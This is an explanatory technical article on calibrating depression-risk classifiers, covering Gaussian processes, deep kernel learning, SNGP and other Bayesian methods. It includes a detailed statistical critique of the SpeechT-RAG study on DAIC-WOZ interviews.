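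The guarantee holds only on average over imaginary clinics. In any one of them, the predicted risks could be too high or too low, especially if there were few labels. There is also no reason to think that real patients' risks follow a function drawn from the researcher's prior. Seeger (2003) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of data, but it limits the gap between the error rates on training cases and new cases and doesn't cover calibration.

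A badly chosen length scale can cause poor calibration. If it is much too short, no patient counts as similar to any other, and a classifier with a prior mean of zero gives every new patient a probability of 50%. At a prevalence of 10%, this produces an ECE of 0.40. If the length scale is much too long, every patient gets nearly the same predicted risk, which is useless for screening even if it matches the prevalence.

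Researchers usually choose a and l by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the score functions in the prior. With few labels, very different length scales can fit almost equally well, and choosing the best one ignores this uncertainty. Williams and Barber averaged over the kernel's settings as well as the scores, which takes more computation but avoids relying on a single choice.

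Distances can also become uninformative when embeddings contain many numbers. Suppose an embedding had 768 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. The distance between two random people would average about 39, with a standard deviation of only 1, so everyone would be almost equally far from everyone else. With a length scale of 1, no two people's scores would be related. With a length scale of 39, the correlation would be 0.61 for a typical pair, 0.64 for an unusually close pair and 0.58 for an unusually distant pair, so the kernel would give similar and dissimilar patients nearly the same correlation.

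Real embeddings are less extreme because their numbers are correlated, so people differ in far fewer than 768 independent ways. But those differences may have little to do with depression. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that distances between raw inputs may not be meaningful, though a neural network can learn features for which they are. As with retrieval, two people's embeddings can be close just because they discuss the same topic. The classifier could then give a depressed patient who talks cheerfully about football a low risk with a low variance, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

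The variance also leaves out uncertainty about the embedding itself. *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) criticises Gaussian processes fitted to a neural network's features for ignoring uncertainty from the raw data. If a transcription error moved a patient's embedding close to those of healthy people, the classifier would treat the new position as exact.

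### When a neural network learns the kernel

If the distances aren't useful, researchers can train a neural network to produce better ones. In deep kernel learning, the network converts each input into new features, and the kernel compares those. Researchers choose the network's weights, like the length scale, by maximising the marginal likelihood. This replaces two or three adjustable settings with thousands or millions.

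Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that this method can overfit badly. They fitted a small network with about 5,400 weights to 200 data points. The resulting curve was jagged and very inaccurate outside the range of the data. An ordinary neural network of the same depth overfitted less, and a Gaussian process with a simple kernel fitted well. The learned kernel had made almost all the points highly correlated, even those that had little relation to each other.

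Their explanation starts from the marginal likelihood for regression, where K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of cases, s² is the noise variance and y is the list of outcomes:

log marginal likelihood = −½ log|K + s²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y + constant

The first term penalises complexity, and the second rewards fitting the data. Ober and colleagues prove that when a² is set to its best value, the second term equals −N/2 for N cases, whatever the rest of the kernel is. They argue that training then improves the objective mainly by lowering the complexity penalty, which a flexible network can do by making all the cases look alike.

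Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2016, dispute this in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They point out that the best value of a² depends on the kernel and the outcomes, so how well the kernel fits the data still affects the first term. If Ober and colleagues' argument were complete, an ordinary RBF kernel would also learn huge length scales and fit nearly straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

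The algebra supports Wilson and colleagues, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments. They accept that a higher marginal likelihood doesn't always mean better predictions for new cases, and that overfitting is one possible reason. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) also warns that a deep kernel can overfit a small dataset while appearing to have low complexity. Most depression datasets are small, so this risk applies to them.

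A safer approach is to train the network first, freeze it, and fit only the Gaussian process to its features. Ober and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 79% | 0.18 |
| Gaussian process on the frozen network's features | 78% | 0.14 |
| Network and Gaussian process trained together, after training the network alone | 79% | 0.15 |
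| Network and Gaussian process trained together from the start | 63% | 0.10 |

The least accurate classifier had the lowest ECE. Freezing the features gave about the same calibration as training everything together, and it was less sensitive to the number of images in each training step. When the researchers enlarged the training set with cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs, the first three classifiers all had an ECE of 0.09, so the advantage over the plain network disappeared.

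They also tried averaging over many settings of the network's weights instead of choosing one. On the original photographs, this gave an ECE of 0.13 with a Gaussian process and 0.18 without one. In the 200-point example, a more thorough version of this approach removed the overfitting completely.

### Measured calibration on ordinary data

Milios and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no earlier study of how well Gaussian process classifiers are calibrated. They tested several methods on nine public datasets with between 11,000 and 4 million training cases. Standard Gaussian process classification and their own method both produced reliability curves close to the diagonal. Their method converts the labels into numbers for which the posterior has an exact formula, and is much faster than the standard one.

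They also fitted a Gaussian process directly to labels of 0 and 1, as if these were measurements. Its predictions were poorly calibrated, but Platt scaling on a held-out fifth of the training data corrected them. In these tests, a proper Gaussian process classifier performed about as well as the cruder model did after recalibration, without needing a separate calibration set. Milios and colleagues didn't include logistic regression in the comparison.

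Williams, Tetali and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*, found very large differences between types of Gaussian process classifier. The table gives the lowest and highest average ECE among the types they tested on seven of their datasets:

| Dataset | Training cases | Test cases | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
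|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 128 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Glass | 164 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Thyroid | 165 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| EEG | 10,980 | 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| HTRU2 | 12,898 | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| MAGIC | 14,020 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| MiniBooNE | 120,064 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The method with the highest calibration error was the same every time. It introduces extra variables to make the posterior easier to calculate, and on the wine data it was 97% accurate with an average confidence of only about 42%. The lowest errors came from Williams and colleagues' method or Milios and colleagues' method, with standard variational classifiers also among the lowest on some of the larger datasets.

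The three small datasets have about as many training cases as the depression interview benchmarks, but their test sets are too small to assess the better methods reliably. On 50 cases, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 70% of the time would have an average ECE of about 0.05 with one bin and 0.11 with five equal bins. The ECE of 0.13 on the glass data, where the best classifier was 71% accurate, could therefore be mostly noise. These datasets also describe each case with only 5 to 13 numbers, so they don't test whether the calibration would hold on a language model's embeddings.

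Williams and colleagues also simulated overlapping categories, which also occur in depression classification, and found that their method became overconfident if it treated the labels as nearly certain. A less extreme setting gave more stable calibration. They recommend choosing the setting with a validation set, so even this Bayesian method needs some held-out labels.

### Comparisons with neural networks

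The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is the best-known way to add a Gaussian process to a large neural network. It replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It also uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each earlier layer can stretch differences between inputs, so that unusual inputs stay far from the training data in the network's features.

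The limit gives only a loose guarantee. In a network whose layers each add a correction to their input, the correction can change a distance by at most a fraction α of its original size. If α is 0.5 and there are 11 such layers, the whole network could still shrink a distance about 2,000-fold or stretch it 86-fold. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, which describes SNGP in detail, says that preserving distances strictly is impossible and probably undesirable, because the network has to discard some information. The case for SNGP therefore depends on tests, and the study reports these ECEs:

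| Task | Plain network | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot requests (BERT) | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, so it takes several times as much computation to run. SNGP came close to or beat the ensemble on every task. The gain was largest on corrupted photographs, where the plain network was very overconfident.

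For photographs, the Gaussian process layer alone accounted for almost all the improvement. The only language task was to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds and recognise those that belonged to none of them. On this task, the layer alone tripled BERT's ECE, and spectral normalisation was also needed to bring the ECE below plain BERT's. The layer did improve detection of out-of-scope requests, with an AUC of 0.90 for plain BERT, 0.94 with the layer and 0.97 with both (SNGP). A clinic might therefore find a Gaussian process useful for flagging unfamiliar patients even if its risk estimates needed recalibration.

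None of the networks in the table had temperature scaling, so the results don't show that SNGP beats a recalibrated network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network, but notes that it doesn't capture the uncertainty that arises because retraining the same network can produce a substantially different solution.

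### Gaussian processes on embeddings

*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits a Gaussian process model to the embeddings of BLIP, a model that handles images and text, without changing BLIP. On questions about images, accuracy stayed at about 78% while the ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.24, a large improvement that still leaves calibration poor.

Because accuracy was 78%, overconfidence can explain at most 0.22 of the original error of 0.56, so most of the error must have been underconfidence. A temperature below 1 might have corrected much of it, but the comparison doesn't include a recalibrated version of BLIP. The kernel also mattered. On one image-text matching task, the method scored 0.79 with the RBF kernel and 0.27 with a kernel that allows rougher functions.

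The most relevant comparison for clinical text uses a Bayesian classifier that is not a Gaussian process. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) classified medical texts by comparing their embeddings. Raw cosine similarities, read as probabilities, had an ECE of 0.78. With a temperature fitted on a fifth of the data, a simple classifier that measures how close a text is to the centre of each category had an ECE of 0.0145 on the rest, slightly better than the Bayesian method's 0.0166. The Bayesian method needed no labelled calibration set, which would be an advantage for a new or rare diagnosis. A clinic with a few hundred labelled cases should try the simple classifier with temperature scaling first, and adopt a Gaussian process only if it does better on the same patients.

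## What did the depression study that joined retrieval with a Gaussian process show?

In *SpeechT-RAG* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to give a language model information about the timing of a person's speech without training the model. Their system puts labelled cases in the prompt to help Llama decide whether a new person is depressed, and a separate Gaussian process supplies a confidence for that decision. They report an ECE as low as 0.0276 on 35 interviews from DAIC-WOZ. That would be excellent calibration on a large test, but this test was small, and the figure probably compares just two averages.

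### From a recording to a set of timings

The system starts by finding acoustic landmarks, which are moments when the sound of speech changes abruptly. The seven kinds include the start or end of vocal-fold vibration, the start or end of friction (as in "s") or voiced friction (as in "z"), and jumps in pitch. *When LLMs Meet Acoustic Landmarks*, an earlier study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), describes software that splits the sound into six frequency bands and looks for sudden changes in energy. For example, it marks the start of friction when power rises by 6 decibels in the three highest bands and falls in two lower ones.

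Every two consecutive landmarks form a pair, and the time between them is the pair's duration. For each type of pair, SpeechT-RAG calculates the mean, median, standard deviation, interquartile range, minimum and maximum duration.

The researchers kept only the types whose durations differed between depressed and healthy people with a p-value below 0.05. The clearest difference was in the time from the start of a syllabic sound, such as a vowel, to the end of voiced friction. It averaged 0.099 (presumably seconds) in depressed people and 0.080 in healthy people (p = 0.0008). Some other pairs were shorter in depressed people, so slower speech alone doesn't explain the differences.

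Some of the selected pairs may differ only by chance. Seven landmarks, each with a start and an end (or a rise and a fall), allow 14 × 14 = 196 ordered pairs, although some may never occur in speech. If the researchers tested all 196 and none truly differed, about ten would still have a p-value below 0.05. They don't mention correcting for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.0003, and none of the pairs would pass.

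The p-values are probably too low. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every healthy value with every depressed value and counts how often the healthy one is larger. This count, U, can't exceed the number of healthy values times the number of depressed values. With one value from each of the 107 training interviews, 30 of them with depressed people, the maximum would be 77 × 30 = 2,310. Even with all 189 interviews, it couldn't exceed 8,930. The five reported values of U range from 23,042.5 to 43,035.5, so each interview must have contributed several values. The test treats every value as independent, but values from one speaker resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent values would.

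The researchers also don't say whether the test included the 35 interviews on which they later evaluated the system. They write only that they calculated durations "across all samples". If those interviews were included, their reference labels helped to choose the features, and the system's labels and confidences would both look better than they should. Selecting the features from the training interviews alone would have avoided this.

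### Choosing the examples

SpeechT-RAG then picks training interviews to use as examples. Most retrieval systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, but this one uses mutual information, which measures how much one set of numbers reveals about another. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so the researchers estimated it with a small neural network that gives each pair of values a score, ψ:

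mutual information ≈ average of ψ over real pairs − ln(average of e^ψ over shuffled pairs)

Training maximizes this quantity, so the network learns to give real pairs higher scores than shuffled ones. If two interviews are unrelated, real and shuffled pairs look alike and the estimate stays near zero.

Two people can speak differently and still have interviews with high mutual information. If every duration in one interview were exactly twice the matching duration in another, either set of durations could be fully predicted from the other, although one person would be speaking at half the speed. This makes mutual information an odd measure for a search that is supposed to find people with similar timing.

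The formula for choosing examples also averages each training interview's score over all the test interviews. If the researchers applied it as written, each training interview has one overall score, and everyone in the test gets the same examples. The system would then use a fixed few-shot prompt instead of searching for cases like the new patient. It would also need recordings of the whole test group, though not their labels, before it could classify anyone, and a clinic that sees patients one at a time doesn't have such a group. The code may have worked differently, because the paper's text describes the examples as those most similar to "the test sample". The publication record doesn't link to any code that could be used to check.

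The formulas require equal numbers of depressed and healthy examples, so Llama cannot infer from the labels how common depression is.

The prompt lists each example's timing statistics and label, followed by the new person's statistics. It doesn't include anything the person said. The published example prompt uses the phrase "statistical feature patterns" without any indication that the numbers describe speech. Llama therefore has to find a pattern in a few rows of numbers, a task for which researchers would normally use a conventional classifier.

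### Better labels on 35 people

The researchers tested the system on the DAIC-WOZ development set, which has 35 interviews. In 12 of them, the person interviewed was labelled depressed. The table gives the average F1 for the two Llama 3 models. "Instruct" is the version trained to follow instructions. In the text rows, the prompt contains transcripts, and an embedding search chose the examples.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
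|---|---|---|
| Transcript, no examples | 0.528 | 0.517 |
| Text, one example | 0.458 | 0.627 |
| Text, two examples | 0.292 | 0.304 |
| Timing, one example | 0.507 | 0.497 |
| Timing, two examples | 0.601 | 0.624 |
| Timing, four examples | 0.651 | 0.692 |

Answering "depressed" every time would give an F1 of 0.51, because it would find all 12 depressed people and wrongly flag the other 23. Both models scored about the same without examples. The best run without examples had an F1 of 0.537, which is only possible if the model flagged 29 of the 35 people, 11 of them correctly.

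With four timing examples, both models clearly beat that baseline, and F1 rose with each increase in the number of examples. This is the study's best evidence that the timings carry some information about depression. The best run had an F1 of 0.733, so it must have found 11 of the 12 depressed people and wrongly flagged seven of the 23 others. It therefore classified 27 of the 35 people correctly, or 77%.

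The advantage of timing examples over text is less clear than the comparison between 0.692 and 0.304 suggests. One text example raised the Instruct model's F1 to 0.627, about the same as with two timing examples. Its best run with one text example made ten errors, against eight in the best run with four timing examples, a difference of two people. The researchers didn't test four text examples. They also changed both the search method and the information in the prompt, so the results can't show that searching by timing finds better examples than searching by text. To test that, they would need to compare the retrieved timing examples with randomly chosen ones.

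The abstract describes the results as comparable to those of fine-tuned language models. With two timing examples, the four Llama 2 models had F1s between 0.516 and 0.563, hardly better than always answering "depressed". The versions that the group had fine-tuned on text alone had F1s between 0.488 and 0.636. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study, fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on both text and landmarks gave 0.695, and a majority vote among three such models gave 0.833. The new system avoids fine-tuning, but it didn't match the group's best earlier result.

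The researchers also examined which timings Llama attended to, using the weight its layers gave to each part of the prompt. The early layers focused on some of the pairs with the lowest p-values. The researchers scored each pair by multiplying its average attention by (1 + 0.5 × the standard deviation across layers). They intended the score to favour consistent attention, but the formula gives a higher score to a pair whose attention varies more. Attention to a number also doesn't show that the number changed the answer.

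### A confidence from a different model

Llama supplies only the label. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process classifier with an RBF kernel to the same timing statistics, and the system reports the larger of the two class probabilities as its confidence.

That number is the Gaussian process's confidence in its own label, which may differ from Llama's. Suppose the Gaussian process, the only part of the system that calculates a probability, gives a patient a 10% risk of depression, and Llama answers "depressed". By the published formula, the system reports "depressed" with 90% confidence, so a clinician would read a 10% risk as a 90% risk.

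The ECE seems to mix the two models in the same way. The Gaussian process uses only the timing statistics, so its confidences shouldn't depend on which version of Llama reads the prompt. Yet the researchers report different ECEs for the two versions:

| Method | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0276 | 0.0274 |
| Gaussian process, Llama 3 8B | 0.0674 | 0.0481 |
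| Dropout, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.340 | 0.003 |
| Dropout, Llama 3 8B | 0.349 | 0.002 |
| "PWLM" | 0.183 | 0.009 |

The simplest explanation is that the researchers compared the Gaussian process's confidence with Llama's accuracy. A low ECE would then mean that the two were close on average, not that the Gaussian process's own probabilities were right.

Reporting the probability that the Gaussian process gives to Llama's label would fix the mismatch. In the example, the system would report "depressed" with 10% confidence. A clinic could also leave Llama out and use the Gaussian process's risk estimate. The researchers don't report how accurate the Gaussian process was by itself, so readers can't tell whether Llama improved on it.

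### An error smaller than one interview

With 35 interviews, one answer changes the accuracy by 1/35, or 0.0286. The best reported ECE is slightly smaller than that. Suppose the average confidence was 79.9% and the ECE used a single bin:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 35 | 74.3% | 0.056 |
| 27 of 35 | 77.1% | 0.028 |
| 28 of 35 | 80.0% | 0.001 |

One more correct answer would have made the calibration look almost perfect, and one fewer would have doubled the error. The standard deviation between runs, 0.0274, is about as much as one interview would change the error. The researchers cite "consistently low standard deviations" as evidence of reliability, but this one is as large as the average error. Repeated runs don't reduce the main uncertainty, because every run tests the same 35 people.

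The ECE depends heavily on the number of bins. The researchers give the standard formula but don't say how many bins they used. They say they calculated the ECE "based on overall accuracy for the depression detection task". If this means they compared the average confidence with the overall accuracy, they used one bin.

The reported 0.0276 is below the noise floor calculated earlier for 35 people at 75% confidence. That floor was 0.06 with one bin and 0.13 with five. With one bin, a perfectly calibrated model would score that low about three times in ten, so the result isn't suspicious. An average that low would be very surprising with five well-filled bins, which is another reason to think there was only one.

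A single bin can't show whether higher confidence means a better chance of being right, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within it. Giving every Llama prediction a confidence equal to Llama's accuracy would produce an ECE of zero.

A Gaussian process could get a similar ECE without learning anything from the timings. In the training interviews, 30 of 107 people (28%) were labelled depressed. If the Gaussian process learned only this rate and gave everyone a 28% risk, its confidence would always be 72%. If Llama then got 25, 26 and 27 answers right in three runs, the ECEs would be 0.005, 0.023 and 0.052, an average of 0.027. The real Gaussian process may have learned much more than this rate. The reported ECE can't show whether it did, but the spread of its probabilities, its AUC and its Brier score could.

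### Comparisons that don't isolate the cause

The ECEs of 0.340 and 0.349 come from Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results. Dropout may work badly with Llama, so beating it doesn't show that a Gaussian process is needed. The Gaussian process also learned from labelled interviews, whereas the researchers don't mention fitting any correction to the dropout probabilities. Temperature scaling fitted on the training interviews, or logistic regression on the same timings, would have been a fairer comparison.

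The 0.183 appears to come from *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease* (Wu, Zhang and Woodland, 2024), where PWLM stands for piece-wise linear mapping, a recalibration method whose correction is a line with several segments. It corrected a classifier that used BERT to read automatic transcripts of the interviews. Zhang and colleagues instead describe PWLM as a speech model trained to detect depression.

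Wu and colleagues fitted the mapping on the 35 development interviews and tested it on the standard test portion, which has 47 other people. They calculated the ECE over equally spaced bins. If the confidences had fallen evenly into five bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have had an average ECE of about 0.11 on 47 people. Their ECE of 0.183 therefore includes a lot of noise that a single-bin score would avoid, and it isn't comparable with 0.0276.

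Recalibration did seem to help in that study. It lowered the ECE from 0.312 to 0.217 for an ordinary neural network and from 0.302 to 0.252 for a network with dropout. These figures are averages over five runs on the same 47 people, so they are also imprecise, but each pair compares the same model with and without recalibration.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their system, which they also call Timing-RAG, significantly improves calibration. None of their experiments separates the effect of retrieval from that of the Gaussian process. A direct test would run prompts with and without retrieved examples, and measure the ECE of each using confidence from Llama's token probabilities and then from the Gaussian process. If the Gaussian process lowered the ECE equally with both prompts, the improvement would not be due to retrieval. In the system as described, retrieval can affect the ECE only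 by changing how many answers Llama gets right.

### Shortcuts in DAIC-WOZ

Even a good result on DAIC-WOZ may depend on peculiarities of the dataset. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained classifiers on only the words of Ellie, the animated interviewer. Ellie's human operator chose from 191 set phrases, so these classifiers saw nothing that the participants said. The table gives the F1 on the 35 development interviews, averaged over the depressed and healthy groups:

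| Classifier | Participant's words | Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a language model for long texts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network, based on keywords | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Requiring both graph networks to agree before labelling someone depressed raised the F1 score to 0.90, the highest reported at the time for text from this dataset.

The classifiers could do this because Ellie's questions depended on the participants' answers. If someone reported a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie asked follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". The graph network relied almost entirely on a few such questions. Longformer did just as well with only the second half of each interview, where these questions usually come, but its F1 fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

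A classifier that uses this shortcut could be well calibrated on DAIC-WOZ. If 80% of the people who were asked about therapy were depressed, 80% would be the right probability for them. But in a clinic that asks every patient about therapy, being asked would have no connection to depression, and 80% would be far too high for most patients.

SpeechT-RAG's timing prompts contain no words, so the text shortcut can't affect them directly, but the recordings might still contain a version of it. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, suggest that the interviewer's speech could give the same clues in audio, though nobody has shown this. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they removed Ellie's voice before finding landmarks. If they didn't, the timings would partly reflect which questions Ellie asked. Burdisso and colleagues also cite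 earlier work showing that gender bias in the dataset inflates results. This could matter for landmarks based on pitch and vocal-fold vibration, since men's and women's voices differ in both.

Results on the development interviews can also be much better than results on the official test set. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) chose the best settings for each classifier on the development interviews, then tested them on the 47 test interviews. F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.59 for the graph network that used participants' words, but only from 0.71 to 0.68 for Longformer. Zhang and colleagues followed the custom of reporting development results and gave none for the test set.

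This practice is widespread. Danylenko and Unold assessed 66 papers that estimate depression severity on DAIC-WOZ and found that only 20 reported results on a held-out test set and only 10 shared their code. They also trained an audio model without Ellie's speech, and its severity estimates were worse than giving everyone the average score.

The most serious doubt about speech timing comes from a larger dataset. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies of depression and speech, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. Twelve of the 25 had the same speakers in both the training and test data, or a high risk of a similar leak. SpeechT-RAG should avoid this problem because the official DAIC-WOZ split keeps each interview in one portion.

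Sha and colleagues then looked for signs of depression in Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from US specialty clinics. It includes depression scores for more than 770 people, 100 of whom screened positive. None of the 11 acoustic measures, including speaking rate, had a correlation with depression stronger than 0.08 in either direction. Classifiers that used all 11 did little or no better than chance.

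The 11 measures didn't include the durations between landmarks, so SpeechT-RAG's timings might still work where those measures failed. Testing the timings on Bridge2AI, with the landmark pairs and the Gaussian process fixed in advance, would show whether the differences found in DAIC-WOZ are real. With about 770 people and five equal bins, the noise floor for calibration error would be about 0.03, low enough to detect a moderate error.

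## What do other Bayesian methods add?

Researchers have also estimated uncertainty by varying a model's weights, by training the model to output a range of probabilities, and by having it describe imaginary patients. These methods can help separate ambiguous patients from unfamiliar ones, which a single probability can't do. But they don't reliably give better-calibrated probabilities than temperature scaling.

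### Ambiguous patients and unfamiliar patients

As with a Gaussian process, a predicted risk of 50% can mean either that half of many similar patients were depressed or that the training data included nobody similar. In the first case, the patient may describe exhaustion, poor sleep and weight loss, which fit both depression and several physical illnesses. Statisticians call uncertainty from overlapping symptoms aleatoric, and uncertainty from limited training data epistemic.

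*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, by Sharma, Patel and colleagues, recommends that the clinic test further when symptoms overlap, because a diagnostic interview or a blood test may settle what is unclear from the patient's words. When a case is unfamiliar, the paper recommends that the model refer it to a person, because the model's probability is unreliable.

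To measure the two, researchers compare several plausible versions of a model. They use entropy, which is 1 bit for a risk of 50% and zero for a certain outcome:

entropy of the average risk = average entropy of the versions + disagreement between versions

The average entropy is the aleatoric part and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Here is the calculation for two invented patients:

| Risks from ten versions | Average risk | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
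|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Five at 5%, five at 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A clinic with a 10% referral threshold would assess both patients anyway. The split matters more for people below the threshold. If nine versions put someone at 1% and the tenth puts them at 41%, the average is 5%, and the clinic normally wouldn't refer them. The disagreement is a reason for someone to look at the case. As with repeated answers, agreement doesn't prove that the estimated risk is right.

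### Dropout, ensembles, Laplace approximations and Dirichlet outputs

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on Qwen3 models fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives ECEs for the 8-billion-parameter models, averaged over four training runs. Winogrande contains common-sense questions with two possible answers, and SLAKE contains yes-or-no questions about radiology images.

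| Method | Winogrande, 160 training questions | Winogrande, 10,234 training questions | SLAKE, 1,681 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.264 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.261 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.082 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.177 | 0.023 | 0.109 |
| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

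Monte Carlo dropout, a SpeechT-RAG baseline, averages runs with random parts of the network switched off. It needs only one trained model, but it hardly changed the ECE in the table. Samplawski and colleagues applied dropout only to the small set of weights that LoRA adds, so the ten runs may have been too similar to reveal much uncertainty. Wu and colleagues also found that Monte Carlo dropout made little difference on depression interviews.

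The ten models in the deep ensemble shared the same frozen base and differed only in their LoRA weights, so they probably made many of the same errors. The improvement was small for the models in the table, but with a 14-billion-parameter model and 2,558 Winogrande questions, the ensemble cut the ECE from 0.139 to 0.044. The ensemble takes ten times the training and storage of a single set of LoRA weights.

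The Laplace approximation used for Gaussian processes can also give the weights of a finished model a bell curve, which is wide for weights that could change a lot without worsening the fit to the training data. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) made this practical for language models by applying it only to the LoRA weights, whose fine-tuned values stay the same. The results are erratic, since the approximation more than halved the ECE on the larger Winogrande set but raised it from 0.028 to 0.351 on a set of easy school science questions. The model got 96% of those questions right, so almost all of the error was underconfidence.

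BLoB, which learns a mean and a variance for many of the LoRA weights during fine-tuning, was more consistent. It slightly beat temperature scaling with 160 training questions. That comparison understates its advantage for a small clinic, because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 extra labelled questions, which a clinic with only 160 training cases would not have. For SLAKE they used a more realistic 355, and temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in the table. With 358 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.04, so temperature scaling left little measurable error.

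Samplawski and colleagues conclude that developers who mainly want good calibration should collect a validation set and use it to fit a temperature. They found Bayesian methods most useful when training data are scarce and the base model knows little about the subject. When they added noise to the radiology images to make them unfamiliar, the plain fine-tuned model stayed confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB and the Laplace approximation became much less certain. Temperature scaling was also competitive in this test.

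With a Dirichlet output, one run of the network gives a distribution of risks. For two labels, the network outputs two positive numbers, a for "depressed" and b for "not depressed". The stated risk is a/(a + b), and a larger total means less uncertainty about that risk. For example, outputs of 3 and 7 give a risk of 30% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, while outputs of 30 and 70 give the same risk with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

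In their 2024 study, which used BERT, Wu and colleagues introduced a version of this for detecting depression and Alzheimer's disease. They describe it as the first study of confidence estimation for this task. These are their ECEs for Alzheimer's disease:

| Method | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.229 | 0.207 |
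| Ensemble of five | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| Dirichlet output | 0.163 | 0.137 |

The Dirichlet network did best and needed much less compute than the ensemble. But the standard test set has only 48 people, and with five evenly filled bins even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 on a set that size, so the gap between the Dirichlet network and the ensemble is too small to show that either is better. On depression, the Dirichlet network was 74.5% accurate and the ordinary network 70.6%, a difference of about two people out of 47.

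The study doesn't show that the total, a + b, identifies unfamiliar patients. The training loss includes a term proportional to r(1 − r)/(a + b + 1), where r is the stated risk. That term shrinks as the total grows, so it favours a high total, meaning high confidence in the risk, even for patients unlike any in the training data. Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the stated risk alone, so this doesn't affect their ECEs, but it would matter to a clinic that used the total to decide which patients to hand over.

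### Inferring a diagnosis from synthetic cases

Sharma and colleagues ask a language model to write descriptions of patients with each possible diagnosis, then check which of these resemble the real patient's description, rather than asking the model which diagnosis fits.

Their main method, M-SMC, begins with a population of candidate diagnoses drawn from a prior, which can be uniform or reflect how common each condition is. For each candidate, the model writes a new description. The software compares the embeddings of the synthetic and real descriptions, and keeps candidates whose descriptions are close enough to the real one. It then draws a new population from the survivors, makes small random changes, and repeats the test with a stricter limit. The weighted share of each diagnosis in the final population is its posterior probability:

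posterior ∝ prior × share of synthetic descriptions close to the real one

Suppose 60% of the descriptions written for depression are close to a patient's text, compared with 20% of those written for people without depression. With equal priors, the probability of depression is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. With a prior of 10%, it is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. A clinic could therefore use its own prevalence as the prior without retraining.

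The study tested this on three collections, none of them psychiatric. One has 300 synthetic descriptions of three mouth conditions, another has published case reports in seven categories, and the third has short symptom descriptions for six physical diagnoses. The table shows the results on the 669 case reports, averaged over six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The AUC measures how well each method's uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones.

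| Source of the probability | Accuracy | AUC for detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases (M-SMC) | 96.0% | 0.923 |
| Token probabilities (softmax) | 46.4% | 0.760 |
| Written probabilities | 53.6% | 0.695 |
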